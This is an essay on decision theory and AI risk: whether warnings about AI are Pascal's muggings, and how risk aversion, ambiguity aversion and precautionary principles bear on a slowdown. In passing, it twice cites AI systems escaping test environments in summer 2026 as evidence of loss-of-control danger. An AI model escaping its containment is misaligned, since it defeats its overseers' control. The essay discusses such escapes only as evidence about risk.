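Wilkinson accepts fanaticism anyway. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria for certain, or to fund research into computing with positronium, a kind of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has perhaps one chance in 10^100 of making infinitely many happy lives possible. His own intuition favours the malaria charity, but he argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

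He also uses the chain of small exchanges, but concedes that some readers would rather reject one of its steps than accept fanaticism. He next argues that someone who prefers a 90% chance of saving two lives to the certainty of saving one should presumably prefer a 90% chance of saving two million to the certainty of saving one million. A person who rejects fanaticism must accept either that such preferences reverse as the numbers grow or that they depend on absurdly small differences in probability.

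Wilkinson thinks the arguments from remote events are stronger. If value has a ceiling, for instance, the good a donation can do depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling, and so partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. A donor might then have to learn about ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. Wilkinson defends this argument against two recent critics in a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

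These arguments make it hard to reject fanaticism without drawbacks, but they don't oblige anyone to pay the mugger. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel replies to Beckstead and Thomas that formal decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people may then set it aside without being irrational. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Tarsney makes the less drastic proposal that someone is required to choose an option only if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely as the alternative to reach that level. Given enough uncertainty about how the rest of the world will turn out, this rule recommends most of the ordinary bets that expected value does, but it doesn't require bets that depend on sufficiently small probabilities.

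A listener can refuse the mugger without settling any of this, just as people could reject a proof that 1 equals 2 before finding the mistake. But they do need to know whether the warning they have received depends on a tiny probability.

### Three probabilities that people confuse

People usually answer the charge that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging by saying that the risk isn't tiny. The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that when its author asked people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction is in the next decade, they gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. None of them argued that a one-in-a-sextillion chance was worth worrying about because septillions of future people were at stake. The author's own guess is about 1%, roughly the share of people who have red hair, which is large enough to reason about without exotic mathematics.

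That reply answers a critic who thinks catastrophe is almost impossible, but not one who thinks that nothing the listener does will make any difference. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, gives an example. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everybody to heaven or everybody to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to rig the coin so that everybody goes to heaven, in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but this is still plainly a mugging, because there is only a tiny chance that handing over your wallet will change the result.

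So the listener needs three probabilities. With invented figures, they might look like this:

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| How likely is catastrophe if nobody does more than now? | 10% |
| How far would a large joint effort lower that? | by 2 percentage points |
| How far does one of 10,000 equal contributors lower it? | by 1 in 500,000 |

A government deciding whether to regulate AI can mostly use the first two rows, because it can organise the effort itself. Two percentage points is too large a probability for a Pascal's mugging. The third row matters to a private person or a small donor, and there the accusation has some force. A reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* who works in AI safety commented that a typical person's influence on the risk may be vanishingly small even if the risk is not.

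Whether 1 in 500,000 is small enough to ignore is partly a matter of custom. Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argues in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* (2023) that people routinely and sensibly act on risks of one in a million. The chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash on a given airline flight is lower than that, yet pilots practise for engine failure and plan for it before every take-off, and people don't regard this as a Pascal's mugging. A single vote in a large election also has roughly a one-in-a-million chance, or less, of deciding the result. Lewis doesn't claim that odds of one in 10^60 deserve the same treatment.

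His examples support acting on small probabilities, but the pilots have better evidence than the AI researcher. Airlines have flown for decades, so engineers know how often engines fail and roughly how much the training helps. The 2 percentage points in the table are a guess, and the true figure might be a hundredth of that, or zero. A small probability estimated from records is a much better reason to act than an equally small one that somebody guessed.

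Thornley thinks a person's chance of averting disaster is high enough that the claim is not a Pascal's mugging. He says almost anyone is at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a message could reach these leaders without changing their decisions.

Readers who disputed his post had better replies. One was that people who cite a high risk are usually discussing what a society should do, so the individual's share isn't in question. Another was that small contributions add up. If all 10,000 contributors in the table dismissed their own share as Pascalian, together they would lose the whole 2 points. This reply works only if the shares do add up. They don't in the alley, where a million people handing over their wallets would achieve no more than one person would.

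Contributions can also backfire. Some people who work on AI safety believe that others in the field are raising the risk. If a project has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to help. If the chances are 50% each, the expected benefit is zero.

### A mugging with realistic stakes

Bostrom's mugger relies on magic, but the one in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* needs only the kind of figures found in serious writing about the long-term future. He approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint. He says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity, and that the brewery, which also develops vaccines, will lose its electricity unless it earns another £2.

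The new Pascal gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the story about the brewery one in a million, so the chance of both is one in a quadrillion. But the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years, long enough for ten quadrillion people to live. The expected value of the pint is therefore ten lives. Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early from some other cause, and cuts the figure by 99%. That still leaves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days (Balfour's mugger says 200, which is an arithmetic error), so Pascal buys the pint.

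The mugger then tells Pascal that he will keep facing the same problem without a mugger, because his everyday choices could affect the far future. If he drives to one shop rather than another, he might collide with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers with an opposite story, in which that shop's pale blue packaging calms a future leader who would otherwise have done something rash. The mugger admires this, but denies that the two stories are *exactly* equal in probability. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, even the smallest difference in probability would matter more than the groceries, so Pascal will have to think about extinction whenever he does anything.

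Hiller and Hasan answer that at least some of these remote risks do balance, as far as anyone can tell. That seems right for the two shops. Nobody has any evidence about which is more dangerous to humanity, and people can't act on a difference they can't detect, even if it exists. But the answer doesn't extend to every claim about the long-term future, because there is evidence that some things, such as developing nuclear weapons, are more dangerous than others.

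### Big bang, low bar

Fear of being mugged can also lead people to dismiss warnings that deserve attention. Price uses the space shuttle *Challenger* to illustrate his rule that worse dangers deserve attention at lower probabilities. Thiokol supplied rubber seals, called O-rings, for the shuttle's booster rockets. Six months before the launch of January 28, 1986, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that the seals could fail and kill people. The day before the launch, with temperatures expected to be below freezing, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to go ahead.

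Their managers at Thiokol agreed at first. NASA officials said they were appalled, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers gave in, the seals failed, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had been aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch. When the physicist Richard Feynman later asked NASA's engineers, they estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. If every launch carried seven people, the first figure would mean one expected death in about 14,000 launches, and the second would mean one in about 14.

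Price argues that AI that could threaten our species should meet a much stricter safety standard than a space shuttle. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. He recognises that this rule is open to Pascal's mugging, since someone could rule out almost anything by claiming that it risks a big enough disaster. He replies that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the objection hardly applies to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

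Thornley's coin shows that the second half of this answer is incomplete, because a high risk doesn't guarantee that anything can be done about it. *Challenger* is an unusually simple case because the risk was considerable, waiting for warmer weather would very probably have removed the danger from the cold, and one committee could decide to wait. No committee can postpone AI in the same way. A listener can use Price's rule to decide which dangers to take seriously enough to investigate, and that is all Price needs to answer people who dismiss the subject. How much to spend on a remedy is a separate question that depends on how well the remedy works.

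### Three questions to ask

A listener can check for a mugging without settling the theory, by asking:

1. Does the case survive if the only people who count are those alive now?
2. Is there an equal and opposite story?
3. Does evidence carry the argument, or only the size of the stakes?

The first question is whether the case still holds without the quadrillions of possible future people. Balfour's pint offers one chance in a quadrillion of saving eight billion living people, an expected eight millionths of a life. Wilkinson cites an estimate that a malaria charity prevents a child's death for about $3,700, so the same £2 would do more than 80 times as much good there. In the AI example, a contributor who lowers the risk of everyone's death by 1 in 500,000 saves an expected 16,000 living people. If the initial risk is the sceptics' 0.12% instead of 10%, the same proportional reduction still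 saves about 190, which is a lot for one career. A case that fails this test isn't necessarily wrong, since future people may matter as much as present ones, but it then depends on the disputed reasoning about tiny probabilities and vast numbers.

The second question is about the effect of the action. Hardly anyone thinks that AI systems escaping from their test environments makes humanity safer, but a slowdown by American companies might either reduce the risk by leaving more time for safety research or increase it by giving the lead to a less careful rival. Unlike the stories about the two shops, these don't cancel automatically, because people can study how large the lead is and whether the rival would slow down too. The listener should count only the benefit that remains after allowing for the opposite story.

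For the third question, it helps to look at how the claimant responds to doubt. Bostrom's mugger responds by raising his offer, from double the wallet to ten times, to 2,000 times and finally to 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. The only evidence he gives is his pale face and black clothes. Boisjoly responded with data about cold seals, and the strength of his argument didn't depend on how many astronauts were on board.

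Warnings about AI contain both kinds of reasoning. The escapes in the summer of 2026 and AI's record of progressing faster than forecasters expected are evidence, and would be equally good evidence if far fewer lives were at stake. Gowers's estimate of eight million expected lives easily passes the first question, since he counts only people now alive, but it assumes that mathematicians can reduce the risk by 0.1%. A donor deciding whether to fund their work should ask for evidence that they can, such as a mathematical result that a laboratory has used to make one of its systems safer.

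## When the probabilities themselves are unknown

A listener may be satisfied that a warning isn't a mugging but still have no single probability to use. In 2023, the worried forecasters put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Two ordinary ways of averaging those figures led to opposite recommendations about the same measure. Decision theorists have proposed rules that use a range of probabilities instead of one, many of them to make sense of how people bet on coloured balls.

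### Ellsberg's urn

In a version of the puzzle on EconPort, an economics teaching site, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a player faces two choices between bets that pay $100:

| | One bet wins on | The other wins on |
|---|---|---|
| **First choice** | red | black |
| **Second choice** | red or yellow | black or yellow |

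Many people pick red in the first choice, because they know that 30 balls are red, and black or yellow in the second, because they know that the other 60 are black or yellow. No single set of probabilities supports both picks. Preferring red to black makes sense only if red is more likely than black. The second choice adds yellow to both options, so preferring black or yellow to red or yellow makes sense only if black is more likely than red.

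Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, thought that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately, rather than from confusion, and follow a consistent rule, although nobody could work out their probabilities from their choices. Their preference for known probabilities over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion, which also affects choices where the odds are known. Someone who would rather have $45 than a fair coin toss for $100 is risk-averse, but the choice involves no ambiguity because the coin's odds are known.

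### Putting a value on a range

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) sets out a rule that fits both picks. The player calculates each bet's expected value under every set of probabilities that seems possible, scores the bet by the lowest result, and chooses the bet with the highest score. This rule is called maxmin expected utility. A bet on red scores $33, while a bet on black scores $0 because there may be no black balls. A bet on black or yellow scores $67, while a bet on red or yellow scores $33.

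Looking only at the worst case is extreme, and some precautionary rules have the same fault. A milder rule, α-maximin, gives some weight to the best case too:

value = α × (highest expected value) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected value)

Here α is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to the best case, though some writers use it for the weight on the worst case instead. Suppose a bet pays $100 with a probability somewhere between 40% and 60%. It is worth $50 to someone with an α of 0.5, who is neutral about ambiguity, and $45 to someone with an α of 0.25. With an α of 0 the rule becomes maxmin, and the bet is worth $40.

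Both rules ignore everything between the two extremes. "Smooth" models instead give each candidate probability a weight, calculate the expected value under each, and average the results so that a low one reduces the average more than an equally high one raises it. For example, someone who thinks 40% and 60% equally plausible could average the square roots of the two expected values, $40 and $60, and then square the answer, which values the bet at about $49.50. A far-fetched probability with a tiny weight usually has only a small effect.

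### Sure benefits, insurance and lotteries

The philosopher Lara Buchak has worked out what these attitudes imply for charity. She compares three programmes, assuming the future may bring a disaster worth −100, an ordinary outcome worth 0, or a triumph worth 100. One programme, such as handing out bed nets, reliably adds a little over 1 to the ordinary outcome. "Existential insurance", such as a campaign against nuclear weapons, lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. An "existential lottery" ticket, such as a project to settle Mars, raises the chance of triumph by one percentage point. All three have an expected value of 1, so someone who maximises expected value has no preference among them.

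A risk-avoidant person values insurance against disaster more than a lottery ticket that raises the chance of triumph by the same amount. In Buchak's theory, they start with the value of the worst outcome and add the value of each possible improvement, multiplied by a reduced version of the chance of doing at least that well. Squaring the chance is one way to reduce it. Suppose disaster and triumph each have a 5% chance, and avoiding disaster and reaching triumph each add 100 units of value. Insurance raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 95% to 96%, and its square from 0.9025 to 0.9216, so the insurance is worth 1.91 units. The lottery ticket raises the chance of triumph from 5% to 6%, and its square from 0.0025 to 0.0036, so the ticket is worth 0.11 units.

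Ambiguity aversion has a different effect. If the insurance and the lottery ticket each change the chances by an unknown amount between 0 and 2 points, their expected values lie between 0 and 2. With an α of 0.25, each is worth 0.5.

| Programme | Expected value | Value to a risk-avoidant person | Value with α = 0.25, if the effect is 0 to 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure benefit | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
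| Existential insurance | 1 | 1.91 | 0.5 |
| Existential lottery | 1 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

So a donor who prefers bed nets to pandemic precautions "because I don't like risk" may be wrong about the reason. When the expected values are equal, risk aversion favours the insurance, and only ambiguity aversion can make the sure benefit the best of the three. Someone averse to both risk and ambiguity could prefer either the insurance or the sure benefit. With the numbers above, the insurance is worth 0.96 to them, slightly less than the sure benefit, but it would be worth 1.15 if their α were 0.3 instead of 0.25.

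Ambiguity aversion can also be a reason to split a donation. Suppose a donor has $200 to give to Alzheimer's research, and two programmes rest on rival theories of the disease's cause, exactly one of which is correct. Each $100 does 2 units of good if the programme's theory is correct and 1 if it isn't. The donor knows only that the first theory has a chance of between 25% and 75% of being correct. Giving everything to one programme has an expected value between 2.5 and 3.5, which is worth 2.75 if α, the weight on the higher value, is 0.25. Splitting the money does 3 units of good whichever theory is correct.

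Splitting works because a low chance for one theory means a high chance for the other. If the two chances were unrelated, both could be low at once, and splitting would leave the range as wide as before. The donor should also look at what others are funding. If most of the money already goes to the first programme, a donor who wants to protect the overall result should give the whole $200 to the second.

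### Whether the danger or the remedy is uncertain

In the insurance example, people knew how likely the disaster was but not how well the remedy worked. Suppose instead that they know a remedy costing 3 would halve the chance of losing 100, but they know only that this chance is between 1% and 10%.

| | If the danger is 1% | If the danger is 10% | Value with α = 0.5 | Value with α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
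| **Do nothing** | −1 | −10 | −5.5 | −7.75 |
| **Take the measure** | −3.5 | −8 | −5.75 | −6.875 |

The ambiguity-neutral listener narrowly declines the measure, but the ambiguity-averse one accepts it. The measure makes the worst case less bad, and an ambiguity-averse person will pay to narrow the range of results in this way. Ambiguity aversion, which counted against the insurance, therefore favours protection here.

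If the remedy is uncertain as well, the answer can change back. Suppose the measure might halve the danger or do nothing. In the worst case, the danger is 10% and the measure wastes 3, for a value of −13. With an α of 0.25, the measure is then worth about −10.6, well below the −7.75 for doing nothing. A slowdown in AI development resembles this case, because people disagree about both the danger and whether a slowdown would work. Whether not knowing the probabilities favors acting therefore depends on which probabilities are unknown.

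### Making a difference or making things better

The ambiguity-averse listener accepted the measure because they compared how things would turn out with and without it. They might instead ask what difference their own action would make. If the danger is 1%, the measure saves an expected 0.5 and costs 3, so it makes things worse by 2.5. If the danger is 10%, it makes things better by 2. With the same α of 0.25, the measure is now worth about −1.4, so the listener declines it.

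Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that a benevolent person should care about how the world turns out. They think many donors who reject work on extinction risk as too risky are really afraid that their own money will achieve nothing. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether the world will be worth 10 (heads) or 0 (tails) if a donor does nothing. The donor can add 10 either way, which makes the world worth 20 on heads and 10 on tails. Or the donor can add nothing on heads and, say, 22 on tails, which makes it worth 10 on heads and 22 on tails. Both options give an even chance of 10, but the second offers 22 where the first offers 20, so it is better for the world. A donor who hates having no effect may still choose the first.

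This objection applies to risk aversion about one's own impact. For ambiguity aversion, Greaves and colleagues use a case in which two donors each bet on the color of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has an unknown mixture. One donor wins if the ball is black, and the other wins if it is red. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn and, say, 11 with the unknown one. If each donor thinks the chance of winning with the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%, then with an α of 0.25 they value that bet at 4.95 lives, compared with 5 for the known urn. So both bet on the known urn, one of them wins, and 10 people live. If both had bet on the unknown urn, one of them would also have been certain to win, and 11 people would have lived.

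Donors might reply that they want their lives to have meant something, and that giving for decades to a project that made no difference would not achieve this. Greaves and colleagues find that wish understandable, but answer that if the meaning was supposed to come from being benevolent, it makes little sense to seek it by doing less good. That seems right for a donor who claims to be doing the most good possible, and it applies even more strongly to a government. A minister who rejects a sensible precaution for fear of wasting money on a danger that never comes is putting their own reputation ahead of the public's interest.

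### How much the attitude matters in practice

In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy applied several of these attitudes to models of real and hypothetical charities. Two of the hypothetical projects aim to reduce existential risk, with effects that could last 10,000 to 100,000 years. The "risky" one would do more good on average, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to do harm. The table gives the benefit per $1,000 in powers of ten, so a score of 4 means at least 10,000 units. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column.

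| Project | Expected value | Avoids the worst outcomes | Averse to making no difference | Strongly averse to ambiguity about the difference made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Conservative existential-risk project | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A donor concerned about the worst outcomes would still rank both existential-risk projects far above the nets. Even a mild aversion to making no difference gives both projects a negative value. Someone who maximises expected value should give up saving 10 people for certain if the alternative is at least a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Rethink Priorities found that a person who insists on at least 3% would not want to fund any of the existential-risk projects. A donor with strong ambiguity aversion would reject the risky project but not the conservative one, so the chance of a project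 backfiring matters a great deal to ambiguity-averse donors. Duffy warns that many of the inputs are guesses, so the model is better evidence of how much these attitudes can matter than of how good any project is.

Ordinary donors do prefer sure things, but apparently not for the reasons these theories give. In *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022) recruited a representative UK sample of 1,506 people and analysed the 1,245 who passed the attention checks. Participants earned 75 pence and could give some of it to either a "sure-thing" charity that provided bed nets, deworming drugs or cash, or a "probabilistic" charity that worked on epidemics, nuclear war or AI risk. Only 36% gave anything, and 85% of those chose the sure-thing charity.

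The researchers then measured each person's attitudes to risk and ambiguity. In the risk task, people earned 2 pence for each box they opened, knowing that one of the 25 boxes held a bomb that would wipe out their winnings. In the ambiguity task, they priced bets on an urn whose contents were known and one whose contents were unknown. About 84% were averse to risk, but only 34% were averse to ambiguity, while 47% were neutral and 19% preferred it. Neither attitude predicted which kind of charity people chose. Their opinion of the charities was a much better predictor, and those who gave to a probabilistic charity tended to rate it as having more impact. In a later task, each person saw just one charity, and 36% gave if its outcome was certain, compared with 23% if it was probabilistic. The one exception in this task was that people whose past giving marked them as pure altruists were more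 willing than others to support the probabilistic charities.

The sums were tiny, and Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes acknowledge that laboratory tests of risk and ambiguity may not carry over to charity. Still, the results suggest that many people avoid the probabilistic charities because they doubt that their work succeeds. If so, better evidence of success would persuade them more than arguments from decision theory.

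### When risk aversion tells against survival

Risk avoidance favoured existential insurance because the disaster was the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, asks what follows if extinction isn't the worst outcome. He addresses longtermists, who give top priority to improving the very long-term future, and points out that humanity might survive for a billion years in misery.

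In his example, a long and very happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and an equally long and intensely miserable one has a probability of 1 in 10 million. Preventing extinction makes both more likely, in proportion to those figures. Someone who maximises expected value gives the happy future a hundred times as much weight as the miserable one, and so strongly favours preventing extinction. Now suppose a mildly risk-averse person raises each chance of doing at least so well to the power of 1.5 instead of squaring it. The weight on the happy future falls to about 1 in 32 million, and the weight on the miserable one rises to about 1 in 7 million. Misery now counts nearly five times as much, and under the theory, they should support a peaceful end to humanity over preventing extinction. The same attitude, which isn't unusually timid, would lead them to take 36 units of some good for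 certain over an even chance of 100 units or nothing.

Pettigrew then extends the argument to people who aren't risk-averse themselves. He imagines the leader of a group of roped climbers who must decide, without consulting them, whether to continue up a dangerous slope. If some of the group would refuse the risk, he thinks the leader should turn back. More generally, he thinks people who choose for others should consider the risk attitudes of everyone affected and give extra weight to the cautious. He argues that since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, everyone should choose cautiously on their behalf. He considers this argument plausible but not definitive.

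Mogensen objects to this use of future people's attitudes in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, and Pettigrew defends the principle in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also object, in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024). They expect many people to agree with Pettigrew about the climbers, but argue that a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent would explain that intuition more naturally. They claim only that the example gives little support to giving cautious attitudes extra weight, not that such a duty exists.

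They also think the principle breaks down when a choice affects who will exist. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who will grow up cautious and be either very happy or very unhappy, or wait and have a different child, who will grow up to love risk and is certain to be moderately satisfied. Whichever she chooses, the principle implies she should have chosen the other, because the first child's caution favours waiting and the second child's love of risk favours having a child now.

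The most practical objection is that someone who fears a miserable future can work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note that, whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from misery to a good future than from misery to extinction. Attempts to hasten extinction would also probably involve war or other catastrophes, which could make a miserable future more likely.

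Buchak's and Pettigrew's examples apply the same theory but rank extinction differently. For a listener who counts only people now alive, a catastrophe that kills everyone is the worst outcome or close to it, so risk aversion is a reason to prevent it. Pettigrew's conclusion requires vast numbers of future people, a chance that most of them suffer terribly, and no better way to protect them.

### Objections to ambiguity aversion

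An ambiguity-averse person can make a plan and then abandon it without learning anything that should have surprised them. Suppose a player wins $100 if the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is yellow, and otherwise wins only if it matches a colour she picks, red or black. Before the draw, a maxmin player plans to pick black, because she would then win on 60 of the 90 balls, which makes the bet worth $67. Then the host offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow before she picks. If he says it isn't, she will switch to red, because there may be no black balls, whereas red must have at least a one-in-three chance.

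She can foresee that if she hears the news, she will in effect hold a bet on red or yellow, which is worth only $33 in the worst case. So she would pay up to $33 for the host to keep quiet. Someone with a single probability for each colour would never pay to avoid information of this kind, and a decision rule that can make people pay to avoid evidence is a worrying one to use for AI safety.

One reply is that she should make a plan and keep to it. Picking black was part of a plan that won on 60 balls, and the host's news doesn't make it a bad plan. A listener can do something similar by deciding before an evaluation how they will respond to each result. Keeping to the plan removes the reason to avoid the news, but it may require her to pick black when red looks safer. Defenders of ambiguity aversion have to accept either that discomfort or sometimes breaking a plan.

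Another complaint is that the range is arbitrary. In the earlier example, the ambiguity-averse listener accepted the measure that cost 3 because the danger was between 1% and 10%, but would have declined it if the range had been 1% to 7%. With an α of 0.25, the top of the range counts three times as much as the bottom, so the most alarming forecaster has the most influence, even though the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

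Gilboa and Schmeidler partly answer this by proving that if a person's choices satisfy certain conditions, only one set of probabilities fits them, provided the set has no gaps. So the range isn't arbitrary as a description of that person. But the proof doesn't show which range people *ought* to have. Nehring (2016) discusses critics who seem to doubt the notion of ambiguity, and observes that economists who treat aversion to ambiguity as a mere taste tend to overlook the ambiguity itself. A listener's range should describe the state of the evidence, and the listener should be able to justify both ends of it.

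Using a single probability doesn't avoid the problem either. The ambiguity-neutral listener declined the measure because the middle of the range was 5.5%, and would have accepted it at 6.5%, a difference that no one can detect in forecasts of AI catastrophe. A listener can, however, work out how far the range would have to move to change the decision. With an α of 0.25 and a lower end of 1%, the measure is worth taking if the upper end is above about 7.7%, so the listener can focus on whether the evidence allows a probability that high.

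## Precautionary rules and their limits

Officials who must act on a danger that science has not settled are more likely to appeal to the precautionary principle than to choose a value for α. The principle is a family of rules that permit or require protection against serious harm before the harm is scientifically established. Supporters point to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease until it was too late to prevent much of the damage. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) counts more than twenty definitions, and they differ enough to lead to opposite advice about AI.

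### The parts of a precautionary rule

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) credits the philosopher Neil Manson with identifying three parts that every version of the principle shares. The harm condition sets out what kind of damage matters, and the knowledge condition sets out how good the evidence must be that an activity could cause it. If an activity meets both conditions, the rule prescribes a remedy, which can be anything from more research to a ban.

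The best-known weak version comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. If there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, the declaration bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Scientists, lawyers and activists wrote a stronger version at a 1998 conference at Wingspread, Wisconsin. Kaivanto quotes a third, even stronger version.

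| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak** (Rio, 1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | A threat, without full certainty | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures |
| **Strong** (Wingspread, 1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if cause and effect are not fully established | Take precautions, and make the activity's supporters carry the burden of proof |
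| **Super-strong** (2002) | Significant damage to health, the environment or future generations | Any risk, if its size or likelihood is uncertain | Stop the activity until science shows that the damage will not occur |

A government can obey the Rio version and still do nothing. Turner and Hartzell point out that it rules out only one excuse for inaction, which is that the danger is unproven. A legislature that refused to slow AI because the industry is too valuable would therefore comply fully. The super-strong version requires proof that an activity will do no damage, to a higher standard than a criminal court requires for guilt. Nobody could prove that about a superintelligence, so a government that applied this version to AI would in effect ban superintelligence permanently.

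The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that a regulator can put the burden of proof on developers but set a standard of evidence lower than certainty. That burden also gives developers a reason to test their products, whereas they have a reason not to investigate if a product is legal until someone shows that it is dangerous. This incentive matters for AI because the companies control the unreleased models and the full logs.

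The word "precaution" is vague too. A company worried about a model could decide not to train it, add safeguards that make an accident less likely, release it to only a few users so that an accident does less harm, or set aside money to repair any damage. Turner and Hartzell count all four as precautions, though setting aside money would not help if the accident caused extinction.

In 2000 the European Commission published a communication on how the European Union should use the principle. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* quotes the Commission on when it applies: uncertainty prevents a full assessment of the risk, and decision makers think the level of protection they have chosen may be in jeopardy. The Commission then set six conditions. Precautionary measures should be:

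- proportionate to the chosen level of protection
- non-discriminatory, so that comparable situations get comparable treatment
- consistent with measures already taken in similar cases
- based on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting
- open to review as new scientific evidence arrives
- able to assign responsibility for producing the evidence needed for a fuller assessment

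A regulator who held back an AI model under these conditions would have to decide who must test it, and reconsider the decision when the results came in. The conditions therefore suit the parts of the argument that someone with access to the model could check, but they are less useful for claims about how a superintelligence would behave.

### The objection that every option is forbidden

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that strong versions of the principle are "literally paralyzing" and give no guidance, because in disputed cases every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. Developing AI at full speed might end in catastrophe. Slowing down might let a less careful rival take the lead, and would delay treatments for people who are ill now. A strong rule that takes account of all these dangers forbids both courses.

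A precautionary rule can support opposite choices, which people miss when they look at one danger at a time. The OECD reports that 409 nuclear reactors opened in the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident, but only 194 in the three decades after it. Opponents of nuclear power had appealed to precaution against accidents and long-lived waste. Now that climate change looks like a far larger danger, the OECD asks whether the precautionary choice is to abandon nuclear power or to keep it. Governments can face the same problem without citing a precautionary principle. Sunstein notes in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that the US Congress and courts have allowed or required regulation based on cautious assumptions without mentioning one.

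Critics object that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, while weak versions are trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel, a philosopher of science, calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. The triviality charge seems overstated for AI, since some people do refuse to act until someone proves the danger.

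One reply to Sunstein is that a precaution need not be a ban. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how American officials dealt with nitrites in the late 1970s. Nitrites in bacon and ham can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, which is often fatal. The Department of Agriculture let producers keep using nitrites but required them to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. The nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, with no loss of protection against botulism.

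That was good regulation, but Steel doesn't think such examples fully answer Sunstein. Even a mild precaution may have side effects serious enough to trigger the same rule that justified it.

### Why a bare possibility is not enough

Manson attacks a version of the precautionary principle that he calls the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe requires a precaution. Pascal's argument for believing in God has this form, with belief as the precaution against hell. The usual objection is that there might instead be a God who punishes people for believing out of fear, so the precaution could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Manson argues that people can imagine a similar outcome for any precaution. Slowing AI could leave humanity without the system that would have stopped an engineered plague. Nobody can show that this is impossible, so the catastrophe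 principle forbids both slowing down and carrying on.

The obvious fix is to demand some evidence before applying the rule. The philosopher David Resnik would require scientific grounds for thinking a threat plausible, such as a precedent, a close analogy or a fit with established theory. Escapes from test environments are a precedent of sorts for loss of control. The plague story has less support, since nobody has identified the plague or shown that only a more advanced AI could stop it.

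Turner and Hartzell warn that if the standard of evidence is too high, the rule no longer covers the cases of scientific uncertainty it was meant for. Steel adds that no fixed standard guarantees consistent advice, because the dangers of the precaution may meet the standard too. For example, evidence that AI companies compete makes the fear that a rival would continue during a slowdown more than a bare possibility.

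### Gardiner's conditions applied to a slowdown

In 2006, the climate ethicist Stephen Gardiner instead proposed limiting where a strict rule, maximin, applies. Maximin favors the option with the best worst case and, unlike the maxmin rule for Ellsberg's urn, uses no probabilities. Applying it everywhere would be absurd. In an example from the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, one option yields 7 in the better of two situations and 6 in the worse, while another yields 15 and 5. Maximin favors the first option because 6 is more than 5. If the better situation is 99% likely, that means giving up an expected value of 14.9 for one of about 7.

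Gardiner would therefore use maximin only when:

1. nobody knows the probabilities, or estimates of them are extremely insecure
2. the decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes
4. the outcomes are realistic

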